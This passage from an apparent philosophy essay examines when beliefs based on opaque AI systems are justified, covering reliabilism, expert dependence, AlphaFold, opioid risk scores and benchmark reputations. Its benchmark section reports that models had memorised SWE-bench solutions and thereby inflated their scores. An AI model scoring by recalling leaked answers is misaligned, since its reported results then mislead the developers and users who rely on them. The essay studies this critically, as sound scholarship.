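Goldman never specified how reliable a process has to be. Schmidt and Blatt say that it must at least produce more true beliefs than false ones, and that people usually expect much more. They argue that the required reliability rises with the ethical stakes.

They rely on a well-known pair of cases about a bank. It is Friday, the queue is long, and you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays, so you drive home and plan to come back tomorrow with your cheque. If being late would only mean a small fine, people are inclined to say you know that the bank will be open. If being late would be disastrous, many would say you don't know until you have checked the opening hours. Your memory is equally good in both cases. Philosophers use the term *pragmatic encroachment* for the idea that practical stakes can affect justification or knowledge, and call those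 who reject it *purists*.

If encroachment is real, a process that counts as reliable for a trivial matter may not count as reliable when lives are at risk. Schmidt and Blatt say that beliefs based on the radiation map would need a very high success rate, because a mistake could put the public and the emergency services in extreme danger. They add that anyone who vouches for such a system should have to give more elaborate reasons as the stakes rise.

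A purist can reply that the stakes affect what a person should do but not whether her belief is justified. The disaster that depends on the cheque has no bearing on whether the bank is open. But it makes a wasted trip much worse, so the hours are worth checking even if she was already justified in believing the bank is open.

How confident must a person be before she acts? Let *p* be the probability that a belief is true. Let *c*₁ be the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *c*₂ the cost of failing to act on it if it is true, both compared with making the right choice. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁, and not acting has an expected cost of *pc*₂. Acting is better when

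(1 − *p*)*c*₁ < *pc*₂

which is the same as

*p* > *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

In the case of the premature baby, the physician who thought a missed infection was nine times as bad as needless antibiotics got her 10% threshold by calculating 1/(1 + 9). The formula assumes that she can only give antibiotics or withhold them. If she can order a quick blood test first, that may be better than either.

Positive results on the medical test are right 16% of the time, so a patient who tests positive probably doesn't have the condition, and nobody would be justified in believing that he does. Yet treating him is the better choice if missing the condition is more than about five times as bad as treating him needlessly. Conversely, the trained police officer may have a well-justified belief that she shouldn't act on. Suppose the map shows no radiation in a room, and she is right 98% of the time when she believes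 such a result. If entering a contaminated room is 99 times as bad as needlessly staying out, she should enter only if the probability that the room is clean is above 99%, so she should stay out.

Higher stakes can also lower the threshold for action. If the physician comes to think a missed infection is 19 times as bad as needless antibiotics, she should treat at a 5% risk of infection instead of 10%. The claim that higher stakes require more certainty fits the officer but not the physician, whose worse mistake is to do nothing. Schmidt and Blatt partly allow for this by suggesting separate limits for false positives and false negatives.

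Defenders of encroachment can point out that "I know the room is clean, but I'm not going in" sounds odd. A purist can explain this by saying that people usually say "I know" to tell others they needn't check further, which would be bad advice when there is still a 2% risk of serious harm. Purists have a harder time saying where the line between reliable and unreliable falls if the stakes don't set it. But they may not need a line, because Goldman already allows justification to come in degrees and the formula for action uses the probability itself.

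The purist view also suits the way people test automated systems. A laboratory can measure how often trained officers are right about the map, and each police force can then decide what risks to take. On Schmidt and Blatt's account, the laboratory couldn't say whether the process is reliable until it knew what every force stood to lose. Vallor and Wu (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so, and they separate epistemic from moral justification. Someone who makes this distinction can accept that a system's outputs are usually true and still say that using it in a given case would be morally wrong.

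### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, objected in a 2020 talk that a system can make an error so bad that people should stop calling it reliable, even if the error is too rare to change its success rate noticeably. Durán's 2025 reply gives the example of a forensic program that nearly always identifies the right suspect and then picks out an innocent person. On Humphreys's view, one such mistake can be enough reason to stop calling the program reliable. Humphreys doesn't say how to tell a serious error from an ordinary one, and Durán assumes that the relevant experts can recognise it.

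Durán's main example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software had such a good record that one failure hardly changed its success rate. The example is strange, though, because the software would have failed on any similar flight. If only similar inputs count, as Buijsman proposes, its success rate for that flight was close to zero, so a reliabilist can say it was never reliable for Ariane 5 without considering how bad the explosion was.

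Durán accepts that serious errors are a challenge, but he does not want to withdraw the judgement that a system is reliable each time one happens. He follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting errors into faults in the calculation, flaws in the method and changes in the surroundings. He links each kind to the reliability indicators that should have prevented it, and then treats random and systematic errors separately.

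A random error might come from a one-off glitch in the computer. Durán compares it to a student who understands the mathematics but guesses wrongly on one exam question. If such an error is very unlikely to recur, people can attribute it to bad luck and keep their opinion of the system. To check, they should run the program at least twice under similar conditions. If it makes the same serious error each time, the error is probably systematic.

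Rerunning a program is of limited use as a check on its reliability. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so a face-recognition program that mistakes an innocent woman for a suspect will repeat the mistake on every rerun, even if she is the only person in a million it gets wrong. Rerunning it shows that the error is repeatable but not how common it is. Some systems can't be rerun. When a reviewer raised this problem about Ariane 5, Durán answered that the case belongs with the systematic errors.

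Durán traces those to indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing. An *inadequate* indicator supports a system in some conditions and not in others. Suppose a face-recognition program does well until people start wearing masks during a pandemic. Durán says that users should suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the masks come off or the developers extend the method to covered faces. People similarly trust their own eyesight to recognise a barn on a clear day but not in fog. Durán's advice is sensible, and it amounts to calling the program reliable over a certain range.

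For *incorrect* indicators, Durán proposes an "anti-defeat clause". A person may keep using an indicator unless a better one is available to her that would make her give up her belief in the output. If she trusts a program to identify criminals because it measures the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, she should replace that indicator with one that requires a link to accepted theories of crime. The new indicator must not itself be defeated by a better one, a condition meant to prevent an endless series of replacements. In the case of Ariane 5, the better indicator would have required the guidance software to be able to handle the 64-bit velocity figure.

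The clause closely resembles Goldman's own 1979 amendment, under which a belief isn't justified if the believer could have used a reliable process that would have led her to drop it. The clause adds the exception for contrary evidence that Durán and Formanek's formula lacks. But it helps only if someone could have found the better indicator before the failure, and such indicators are easy to think of after an accident.

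*Missing* indicators are harder to deal with, because nobody has thought of them. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn as someone who shops around for drugs, because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. No one had considered that possibility when judging the system. Durán proposes to "supercharge" the social indicators by letting the relevant community debate an output and override earlier judgements of the system's reliability. He would reserve this for critical outputs, since checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the system. He thinks checking Kathryn's medical history would let people keep regarding NarxCare as reliable.

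But a physician who checks Kathryn's history and finds the mistake makes her own beliefs more reliable, not NarxCare, because she combines its output with another source of information. That is a good reason to check, and it supports Schmidt and Blatt's view that the process includes the user.

Durán's last example is BenevolentAI. The drug baricitinib is risky for patients with weak immune systems, but he sees no reason to call the system unreliable for everyone else, and he concludes that an output can be a serious error in one context and not in another. He also thinks that rare but serious errors are a problem for every theory of how people can justify an algorithm's outputs, including transparency. He worries that Humphreys is asking for more assurance than any theory could give.

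These replies change reliabilism more than they defend it. The conditions about masks and immune systems only narrow the range of cases, and the anti-defeat clause has a precedent in Goldman. But Durán also seems to accept that reliability depends on the quality of a system's outputs as well as how many are right, and he lets a community's verdict take precedence over other evidence. Neither idea fits a theory that bases justification on how often a process leads to truth. Buijsman leaves open whether worse errors should count more heavily in measuring reliability.

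A simpler defence for reliabilists is that severe mistakes are a reason not to use a system, but don't make beliefs based on it less justified. Suppose one program is wrong about 5% of patients, and each mistake leads to an unnecessary blood test. Another is wrong about only 1%, but each of its mistakes is 100 times as bad. Beliefs based on the second program are true more often, so they are better justified. But over 100 patients, the second program's mistakes do as much harm as 100 unnecessary blood tests, while the first program's lead to only 5, so a hospital would do better to buy the first.

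A single error can still be a good reason to stop believing a system, if it is evidence about other cases. In a well-known example that Durán mentions, a program meant to tell huskies from wolves labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background. Once somebody has found this cause, they can predict that the program will probably mislabel other huskies in the snow. Humphreys is right that one error can outweigh a long record of success, but the reason is what people can learn from it about the next case. If investigators found that the forensic program's mistake really was a one-in-a-million accident, the program would be as reliable as it was before. A court would still have good reason to demand other evidence before convicting anyone.

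## Does dependence on experts extend to dependence on machines?

The physician can't check most of what she believes about medicine. She didn't run the trials behind the antibiotics she prescribes, and when a radiologist tells her that a patient has a blood clot in the lung, she believes him even if she can't see it on the scan. If these beliefs are justified even though she lacks the evidence for them, perhaps her belief in the sepsis program's warning can be justified in the same way.

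Hardwig (1985) gives the classic defence of such beliefs in *Epistemic Dependence*. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

### Believing on an expert's word

Suppose an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a proposition p. A layperson, B, has none of those reasons but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig claims that B then has good reason to believe p. B needs grounds for thinking that A has carried out the inquiry that p calls for. A physician relying on a radiologist, for example, has such grounds because she knows that the radiologist trained for years and has looked at the scan.

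Hardwig applies this even when B hasn't carried out the inquiry, isn't competent to do so and perhaps never could be, can't judge whether A's evidence is good, and may not understand it. He says he is in this position with relativity, since he struggled with first-year calculus. He still thinks B's belief can be rational, mainly because he finds the alternative absurd. People in a complex culture collectively know far more than any one of them could learn, so if it were irrational to believe things on other people's authority, individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more.

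This argument shows that some dependence must be rational, but it doesn't show which cases are. Hardwig accepts that someone who relies on an expert can be careful and still be fooled by a fraud, and that their belief can be rational even if it is false.

He also thinks that B's reasons are odd, because they aren't evidence for p and support only the claim that A knows what he is talking about. He argues that the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than before. And if several people believe p on one another's authority, the chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Relying on a machine seems to break this rule, because if the physician believes the warning because the program gave it, and nobody can trace how the program reached it, there may be no such person.

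Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the claim that B has no evidence for p. The claim looks wrong if evidence is whatever makes a proposition more probable. Suppose the physician thinks there is a 10% chance that her patient has a clot. The radiologist reports a clot in 90% of patients who have one and in 5% of patients who don't. If he reports one here, the probability rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. His report is evidence of a clot for her, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. Hardwig is right that the report would add little for someone who had already studied the scan as expertly as the radiologist did, because the report is based on the scan.

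The calculation uses only the radiologist's success rates. A program with the same rates would also raise the probability to 67%, whether or not it has reasons for its output. So if Almassi is right, the chain can end with a person who has the program's output and good evidence of how often such outputs are true. Hardwig writes in a footnote that most of his paper would still hold if he lost the dispute about evidence, but the dispute matters a great deal for machines.

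### Ninety-nine authors

Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who had studied short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the 99 wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might call for.

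Hardwig reduces this kind of work to five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o are true, so is p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

Suppose there is no other way to find out whether p is true. D makes the final inference but has taken both n and o on authority. Hardwig argues that either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p, or the group knows p and no individual does. He suspects that people will find group knowledge easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence. One could also deny that anybody knows p, but then much of modern science wouldn't be knowledge.

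In the original case, the five people have all the evidence between them. If a neural network takes A's place, the group's only evidence for m is the network's output and what they know about its performance, so group knowledge no longer preserves the old idea. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts this consequence. It uses the philosopher Alexander Bird's theory, which doesn't tie scientific knowledge to individual minds, to argue that such knowledge can be strongly opaque. *The epistemic cost of opacity* sets a stricter standard for individuals. It argues that a doctor who gets true beliefs from an opaque system may not have knowledge, even with evidence that the system is reliable, because from the doctor's perspective those beliefs could easily have been false. Even if that is right, the doctor's belief might still be justified, and a justified belief may be all the doctor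 needs to treat a patient.

### Who can answer for an opaque system?

In a 1991 article, Hardwig argued that the trustworthiness of the people in a research community is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". A physicist who can't check a colleague's measurements depends on her being honest and careful, so his justification rests partly on her moral and intellectual character.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has extended this picture from colleagues to whole communities and their instruments. He writes that scientists depend on a wide network of people who "police" their communities, including the reviewers who decide what gets published. An instrument has no responsibilities, but it is the product of careful work by people who have them and can be expected to meet them. On this view, a nurse who relies on a thermometer depends on the people who designed and calibrated it.

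Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this picture breaks down when nobody understands the instrument. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists often depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if they can trust someone to answer for the work.
3. Only agents who can take responsibility for their actions are fit to be trusted in this sense.
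4. An AI system is not such an agent, so a person must answer for it, and to do that the person must understand how it works.
5. Nobody fully understands how an essentially opaque AI system works.
6. So when scientists depend on such a system, there is nobody they can trust to answer for it fully, and their dependence fails the test in premise 2.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory theory that fits both the way scientists use these systems and the need for trust, but she doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using them. In her view, Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well but don't separate trust from reliance or ask who is responsible.

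She considers treating a scientist and an AI system as a single "extended" agent, with the scientist responsible for what it does. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard hold that such an agent exists only if the human can monitor the instrument, and the AI system's opacity prevents this. Andy Clark drops that condition, but then the scientist is responsible for something she can't monitor.

Premise 5 requires that nobody can understand the system, not only that its user can't. Boge and Paul Grünke call this "fundamental" opacity. The premise is plausible for large neural networks, since the limits that stop one person from following billions of steps apply to everyone.

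Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, rejects premise 2. He says that a scientist who trusts a colleague's report assumes that the colleague has good reasons for it, while one who merely relies on the colleague assumes only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on hitters in this sense, although even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. Machery also discusses a senior scientist who found that a member of her laboratory had been inventing his data. He says she can still rely on colleagues when she has real evidence of their competence and good intentions, so she needn't give up research or go on trusting people blindly.

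This may be a sensible way to treat colleagues, but it doesn't transfer easily to machines, because a neural network isn't trying to have good reasons. Machery also says that someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it *might* be true, but the physician wants to know whether she can believe that her patient has sepsis.

Premise 4 is easier to attack, because people often answer for things they don't fully understand. A company that makes lithium tablets can answer for their purity and for how patients did in its trials without knowing why lithium works. Koskinen denied in 2024 that developers can be epistemically responsible for the processing of an opaque system. *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to her, argues that they can, and adds that some uncertainty is inevitable even in research that only humans carry out. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that human minds are often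 opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense. The radiologist may see a clot at once and be unable to say exactly how he recognised it. He couldn't answer for that judgement if doing so required full knowledge of how he reached it.

Still, users depend on more than developers can answer for. Koskinen describes a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. Before anyone discovered this weakness, a developer could have vouched for a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs, but not for its resistance to such a patch.

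Koskinen also worries about value judgements, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. Somebody makes that judgement when choosing the alarm threshold for a sepsis program. But training may lead the program to miss more cases among women than among men without anybody deciding that this is acceptable. Testers can find such a difference by comparing the two groups, and somebody can then take responsibility for accepting or correcting it.

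### What scientists checked about AlphaFold2

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) offers a counterexample to Koskinen. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape it folds into. Nobody can follow how it does this, but Ortmann argues that scientists may depend on it because experiments have established that it is reliable. In his view, the tests must be convincing for the use in question, and "trustable researchers" must have carried them out properly.

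The best-known tests are in CASP, a competition for predicting protein structures. Every two years since 1994, according to *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023), research groups have predicted structures they didn't know and compared their predictions with experimental results, obtained for example by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein or imaging frozen molecules with an electron microscope. One of CASP's scores averages the percentages of a protein's amino acids that the prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. If the percentages are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is about 84 out of 100.

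In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 was often nearly as accurate as experiments. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, writes that AlphaFold2 largely solved structure prediction for single protein chains.

This was much better evidence than Wu and Zhang's test of their own classifier of "criminal" faces. DeepMind's researchers didn't know the answers, so biologists didn't have to take the company's word for the results. Biologists still had to trust the organisers to keep the answers secret and the experimenters to measure the structures properly. So AlphaFold2 is a counterexample to premise 4 of Koskinen's argument but not to premise 2. Someone still has to take responsibility for the test, but they don't need to understand the network to do so.

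It is less clear how far biologists depend on AlphaFold2. Berkeley Lab reports that a research team advises treating its predictions as very useful hypotheses that experiments should confirm. A biologist who always followed this advice would base her final belief on the experiment. But *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* stresses that AlphaFold also produces predictions that nobody has tested, and anyone who believes one of those depends on the system in the sense that worries Koskinen.

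AlphaFold2's success in CASP doesn't justify believing every prediction it makes. CASP can use only proteins whose structures somebody has measured, and these may not be typical. Some proteins also switch between two stable shapes. According to Chemistry World, Lauren Porter's team at the US National Institutes of Health found that AlphaFold methods correctly identified only one of seven such proteins that weren't in their training data. Newer versions need their own tests. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but in the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral argues that people can't trust its predictions the way they can trust AlphaFold2's.

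### When nobody can look up the answer

Ortmann's reply works best when people can find the right answer without using the system. Experimenters can often measure a protein's shape, for example, although it is hard. But for a program that uses recordings of patients' speech to judge whether they are depressed, the only available standard may be psychiatrists' diagnoses. A test would then measure agreement with psychiatrists, much as studies of Watson for Oncology measured agreement with cancer specialists. If the psychiatrists are right about 90% of patients, a program that was always right would score 90%, and one that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. Such a test can't show that the program is better than the psychiatrists, and anyone who believes the program because of the test is also depending on the psychiatrists.

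Governments have to act on forecasts of the climate in 2100 before anyone can check them. Researchers can test a climate model on past decades, but they need a reason to think it will still work when there is much more carbon dioxide in the air. They have one if the model is built on physical laws, because those laws will be the same in 2100. They would have much less reason to trust a neural network that had learned only patterns in past weather, even if it had done equally well on the past. So when tests can't show whether a method will keep working, people depend more on experts who can explain why it should, and Koskinen's question about who can answer for the system becomes harder to avoid.

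Research at the frontier also depends on experts. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* calls an answer fragile if it comes without steps that people can inspect, and says that somebody very skilled needs to check it. That person can often look for a proof in mathematics, but may have to design a new experiment in other fields.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

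In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) doubts that testing is enough even when the right answers are available. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). But he argues that this justification can't come from past success alone, and that it differs in kind from their justification for relying on instruments or experts.

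He says deep learning's overall record is no help because nobody knows how many models failed and went unreported. A particular model's record isn't enough either. Two models can do equally well in a test and behave very differently in use, and in many fields unusual cases are so varied that a test will miss a lot of them.

A random test can give a fair estimate of a program's overall success rate even if it misses many types of unusual case. Suppose a hospital sees 200 rare types of patient, each making up 1 in 1,000 of its patients. A random test of 1,000 patients has about a 37% chance of missing any given type, so it will probably miss more than 70 of them. The estimate is still fair because the rare types that turn up by chance represent the ones that don't. So Duede's argument is strongest when the program is used in a place with different cases, or when someone needs to know about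 a type that the test missed.

According to Duede, some instruments work by exploiting a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, and that electron frees others until there is a measurable charge. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain why their lenses magnified, but they could rely on their telescopes within limits they had tested, because light would keep passing through the glass in the same way. A neural network, by contrast, is a mathematical function, and Duede sees no such direct physical link between the world and its output.

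Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. Duede puts computer simulations in this group, because scientists know the equations and the methods for solving them and could in principle do the calculation by hand. He disagrees with Durán and Formanek because he doesn't regard such simulations as opaque in the way that matters. For a neural network, scientists know the arithmetic but not which principles, if any, the trained network follows.

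Duede argues that the model of an expert fails as well, using the example of a physicist who accepts a theorem without being able to follow the proof. She knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed his proof. These are good reasons only because somebody can evaluate the proof, and Duede quotes Hardwig on how chains of authority must end. Even if a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them. Heat maps and similar methods estimate how the output would change if the input changed, which is quite different from asking an expert for his reasons. Ross, in *AI and the expert*, is more optimistic and thinks that people's relation to some opaque systems may be similar enough to a layperson's relation to an expert that the latter can serve as a model for using those systems ethically.

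Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new type of justification, but he says little about it beyond pointing to techniques that study neural networks by observation and experiment. Computational reliabilism is simpler. It holds that telescopes, simulations and neural networks all justify beliefs by being reliable, though people need different evidence of reliability for each. Durán and Formanek count past success as only one of four sources of that evidence.

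On this point computational reliabilism seems more convincing. The astronomers learned their telescopes' limits by testing them, so past success mattered for physical instruments too. The physics of light gave them a further reason to expect the same behaviour between tests. People have fewer such reasons for a neural network, as the altered picture of a panda showed, so they need to test it more widely. This difference is important, but it seems to be one of degree.

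### What carries over to a machine

Hardwig's main conclusion also applies to machines. The physician can have good reason to believe a program's warning even if she can't check it and nobody can fully explain it to her. If hospitals could collect excellent evidence that a program was right, it would be odd if physicians who knew of this evidence were irrational to use it.

Hardwig's account of why a layperson should believe an expert is harder to apply to machines. He defines experts by the inquiry they have carried out rather than by whether their views are true, because people can often tell who has done the work even when they can't tell who is right. The developers of a diagnostic program investigated how to build it, but none of them has examined the patient. A newly qualified radiologist has training and can give reasons for his reading of a scan before anyone has counted his mistakes.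 An untested program has nothing comparable, so evidence of how often it is right matters even more for a program than for a person.

A person with reasons can also deal with objections. Hardwig thinks a layperson may object to what an expert tells her but should let the expert judge whether the objection is good. If the physician mentions that her patient had lung surgery last week, the radiologist can look at the scan again and decide whether the surgery explains the shadow. The sepsis program can take the surgery into account only if its inputs include it. A language model could reply to the objection, but someone would have to test how often such replies are right before the physician treated them as an expert's verdict.

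Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's opinion if the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. The company that sells the sepsis program has an interest in how well people think it works, so Hardwig's 1991 claim about character still applies to the people who sell and test the program. If the company's own tests are the only evidence, the hospital depends on the company's honesty and care, much as the physicist depends on his colleague's. A hospital that repeats the tests on its own patients depends on the company much less, though its physicians must then trust whoever ran those tests.

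## How can a reputation for accuracy lead to unjustified deference?

A physician who changes her diagnosis because of a sepsis program's warning may have nothing to go on except the program's reputation, such as a colleague's praise or the fact that other hospitals have bought it. One argument that her deference is unjustified runs as follows:

1. People who use an opaque system can't check how it reached its output.
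2. So if they have adequate grounds for deferring to it, those grounds must be evidence that it is reliable on cases like theirs.
3. Most users have no such evidence of their own. They know only that the system has a reputation for accuracy, which they got from other people.
4. A system can have that reputation without being reliable on their case.
5. Because the system is opaque, users rarely notice the errors that would correct its reputation.
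6. So how far people defer to a system depends on its reputation and not on its reliability.
7. Deference of that kind is unjustified, even when the system's answer is right.

This argument combines points from different authors. Step 2, the need for evidence of reliability, comes from Schmidt and Blatt, who write that people who act responsibly can't simply assume that a system's results are correct.

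Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that anyone who doesn't understand why a claim is true should keep evaluating the reliability of its source. Hila accepts that people sometimes have to rely on experts, as a commuter relies on engineers when she crosses a bridge. But people have a duty to apply the highest standards in their own fields, which for a physician would include diagnosis.

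Hila treats language models as fairly reliable transmitters of what people have already worked out, and predicts that this reliability will discourage people from learning and reasoning. This worries Hila more than false reputations do. If the prediction is right, fewer people will be able to spot a system's mistakes, and future models will have less well-checked material to learn from. That would strengthen the claim that errors go unnoticed (step 5), because users would miss even mistakes that someone who knows the subject could see. Hila allows that a shortage of reliable knowledge might give people a new incentive to reason for themselves.

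Vallor, Wu, Andrew Smart and two others give some support to the claim that most users have only a reputation to go on (step 3). They ask why machine learning has spread so widely when even specialists can't explain why one model works better than another, and they argue that people implicitly adopt reliabilism. In their view, anyone who uses a model's output in a decision is treating it as believable because the model is reliable, and reliabilism doesn't require her to prove that the model is reliable. This describes users who take reliability for granted well. But the evidence for it is mostly that machine learning is widely used, and people can use a system without believing its output, for example because their employer tells them to.

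The same paper gives the example of dragonflies, which find water by looking for polarized light. Oil polarizes light far more strongly than water does, so they land in pools of oil and get stuck. Polarized light is a good sign of water only where there isn't any oil, and a reputation for accuracy is likewise a good sign only where inaccurate systems seldom acquire one.

### An opioid score and a patient's word

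Physicians often have to decide whether to prescribe opioids for pain that doesn't show up on any scan, and they may have little to go on except what the patient tells them. In the United States, many of them also see a score from NarxCare, a program that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that physicians trust such scores more than they trust the patient.

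Her main example is Kathryn, the woman whose record included prescriptions for her pets. In July 2020 a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell and told her she probably didn't know how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. Pharmacies also refused to serve her. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference.

Pozzi explains this using the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea that people deciding whether to believe a speaker look for "markers of trustworthiness", such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi thinks the risk score has become such a marker, so physicians discount what high-scoring patients tell them. She calls this testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word less credit than it deserves for reasons unrelated to how believable it is. She thinks physicians can disbelieve patients, but need good reasons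 to do so.

Kathryn's case also shows that deference can stop people from finding an error, even when someone present could point it out. She was the person best placed to know that her score was wrong, but because of that score, nobody listened to her.

Pozzi also observes that when one prejudiced doctor refuses to treat a patient's pain, another may correct the mistake, but every doctor who consults the program sees the same score. If a hospital and two pharmacies all rely on that score to turn a patient away, their refusals amount to one opinion, even though they may look like three independent ones.

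In *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), a companion paper, Pozzi writes that the company behind NarxCare doesn't publish the sources of its data, so outsiders can't reproduce or validate the scores. Travelling a long way to a pharmacy and getting prescriptions from several physicians are reportedly among the factors that raise a score. But people in the countryside have to travel, and people with serious illnesses often need several specialists. Pozzi draws on Oliva's law review article *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), which argues that such programs worsen discrimination by race, sex, income and health.

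These are reasons to doubt the scores, but they don't show how often the scores are wrong. Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports on the first outside evaluation of a different product, an opioid score developed in 2019 by Epic, the company behind the sepsis model. The evaluation found that Epic's score was poor at predicting which individuals would overdose, but NarxCare could be better or worse.

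The evidence about physicians' behaviour is also less direct than Pozzi's argument needs. She cites a study by Gillian Leichtling and colleagues in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles in a monitoring program, except for acute conditions they could verify. Such a profile can contain a patient's prescription history as well as a score, and overlapping prescriptions are themselves a reason for caution. Some physicians may also fear legal action, which Pozzi mentions can follow if the authorities label them as overprescribers. A physician who refuses a prescription for that reason is acting on the score, but she may not believe it, and she might still refuse if everyone knew the scores were poor.

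The company advises that its scores should "aid, not replace" medical decisions. *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with clinicians who use NarxCare, begins by noting that little is known about how such tools affect clinical encounters.

Burns, in a commentary on Pozzi's argument, describes the prescriber's problem as balancing the patient's credibility against the score. If the patient merely denies misusing opioids, her word should probably not count for much, since people who do misuse them would usually deny it too. But if she explains that some of the prescriptions were for her pets, one call to the vet could settle the question, and a physician who fully defers to the score would not make that call.

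### How a benchmark kept its reputation

The way reputation and reliability can differ (step 4) is easier to see where somebody has gone back and checked. Programmers who want a language model to write code can't easily test every model themselves, so many look at scores on a benchmark, a standard set of problems. For some time, the usual benchmark for coding was SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 problems come from bug reports and requests in real open-source projects. A model gets the report and the existing code, and it solves the problem if its changes pass all the tests, which it isn't shown.

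OpenAI released this set in August 2024. It first had experts review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three checking each one independently, and removed the flawed ones. Epoch AI, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also told readers that the error rate was "relatively low".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws, so at least 16% of the full set is flawed. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, which makes a model's score too low. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

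OpenAI also found a fault that inflates scores. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human solution, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems, so the models must have seen these in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

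So a score of 80% could be too low or too high, and a programmer who saw only the number couldn't tell which. OpenAI was criticising its own work, and its evidence of contamination includes one of its own models. That is some reason not to suspect it of wanting to discredit the benchmark, even though it sells models that competed on it and Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history.

Even a sound score may not measure what a programmer wants to know. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of software from the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, some for poor style and others because the code didn't work properly.

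The maintainers were strict with people too, accepting only 68% of the human solutions, although the projects had adopted all of them. METR therefore scaled the results so that a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark. METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and that newer models might do better. But anyone who took a benchmark score of 60% to mean that a model would fix 60% of the faults in her own project was probably expecting too much.

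Anyone could read the benchmark's problems and tests, yet OpenAI took about 18 months to publish these faults, and finding them required several engineers per problem. So the argument puts too much blame on opacity for keeping errors hidden. Errors can also survive because checking takes more work than people are willing to do.

People did eventually correct the reputation, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". But OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, and when it audited that benchmark, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Developers who had followed OpenAI's recommendation had again relied on a reputation that nobody had checked well enough.

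### What is a reputation worth?

These cases show that a reputation for accuracy can mislead, but they don't show how much confidence people should place in it. That depends on what share of systems are accurate and how often inaccurate ones get a good reputation.

Suppose that half of all diagnostic programs are reliable, and right about 95% of patients, while the other half are right about only 70%. Suppose also that 90% of the reliable programs have a reputation for accuracy, and so do 60% of the unreliable ones. Out of 100 programs, 45 reliable ones and 30 unreliable ones then have a good reputation. If a physician knows only that her program is one of these 75, the chance that it is reliable is 45/75, or 60%. She should expect it to be right about

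0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

of her patients.

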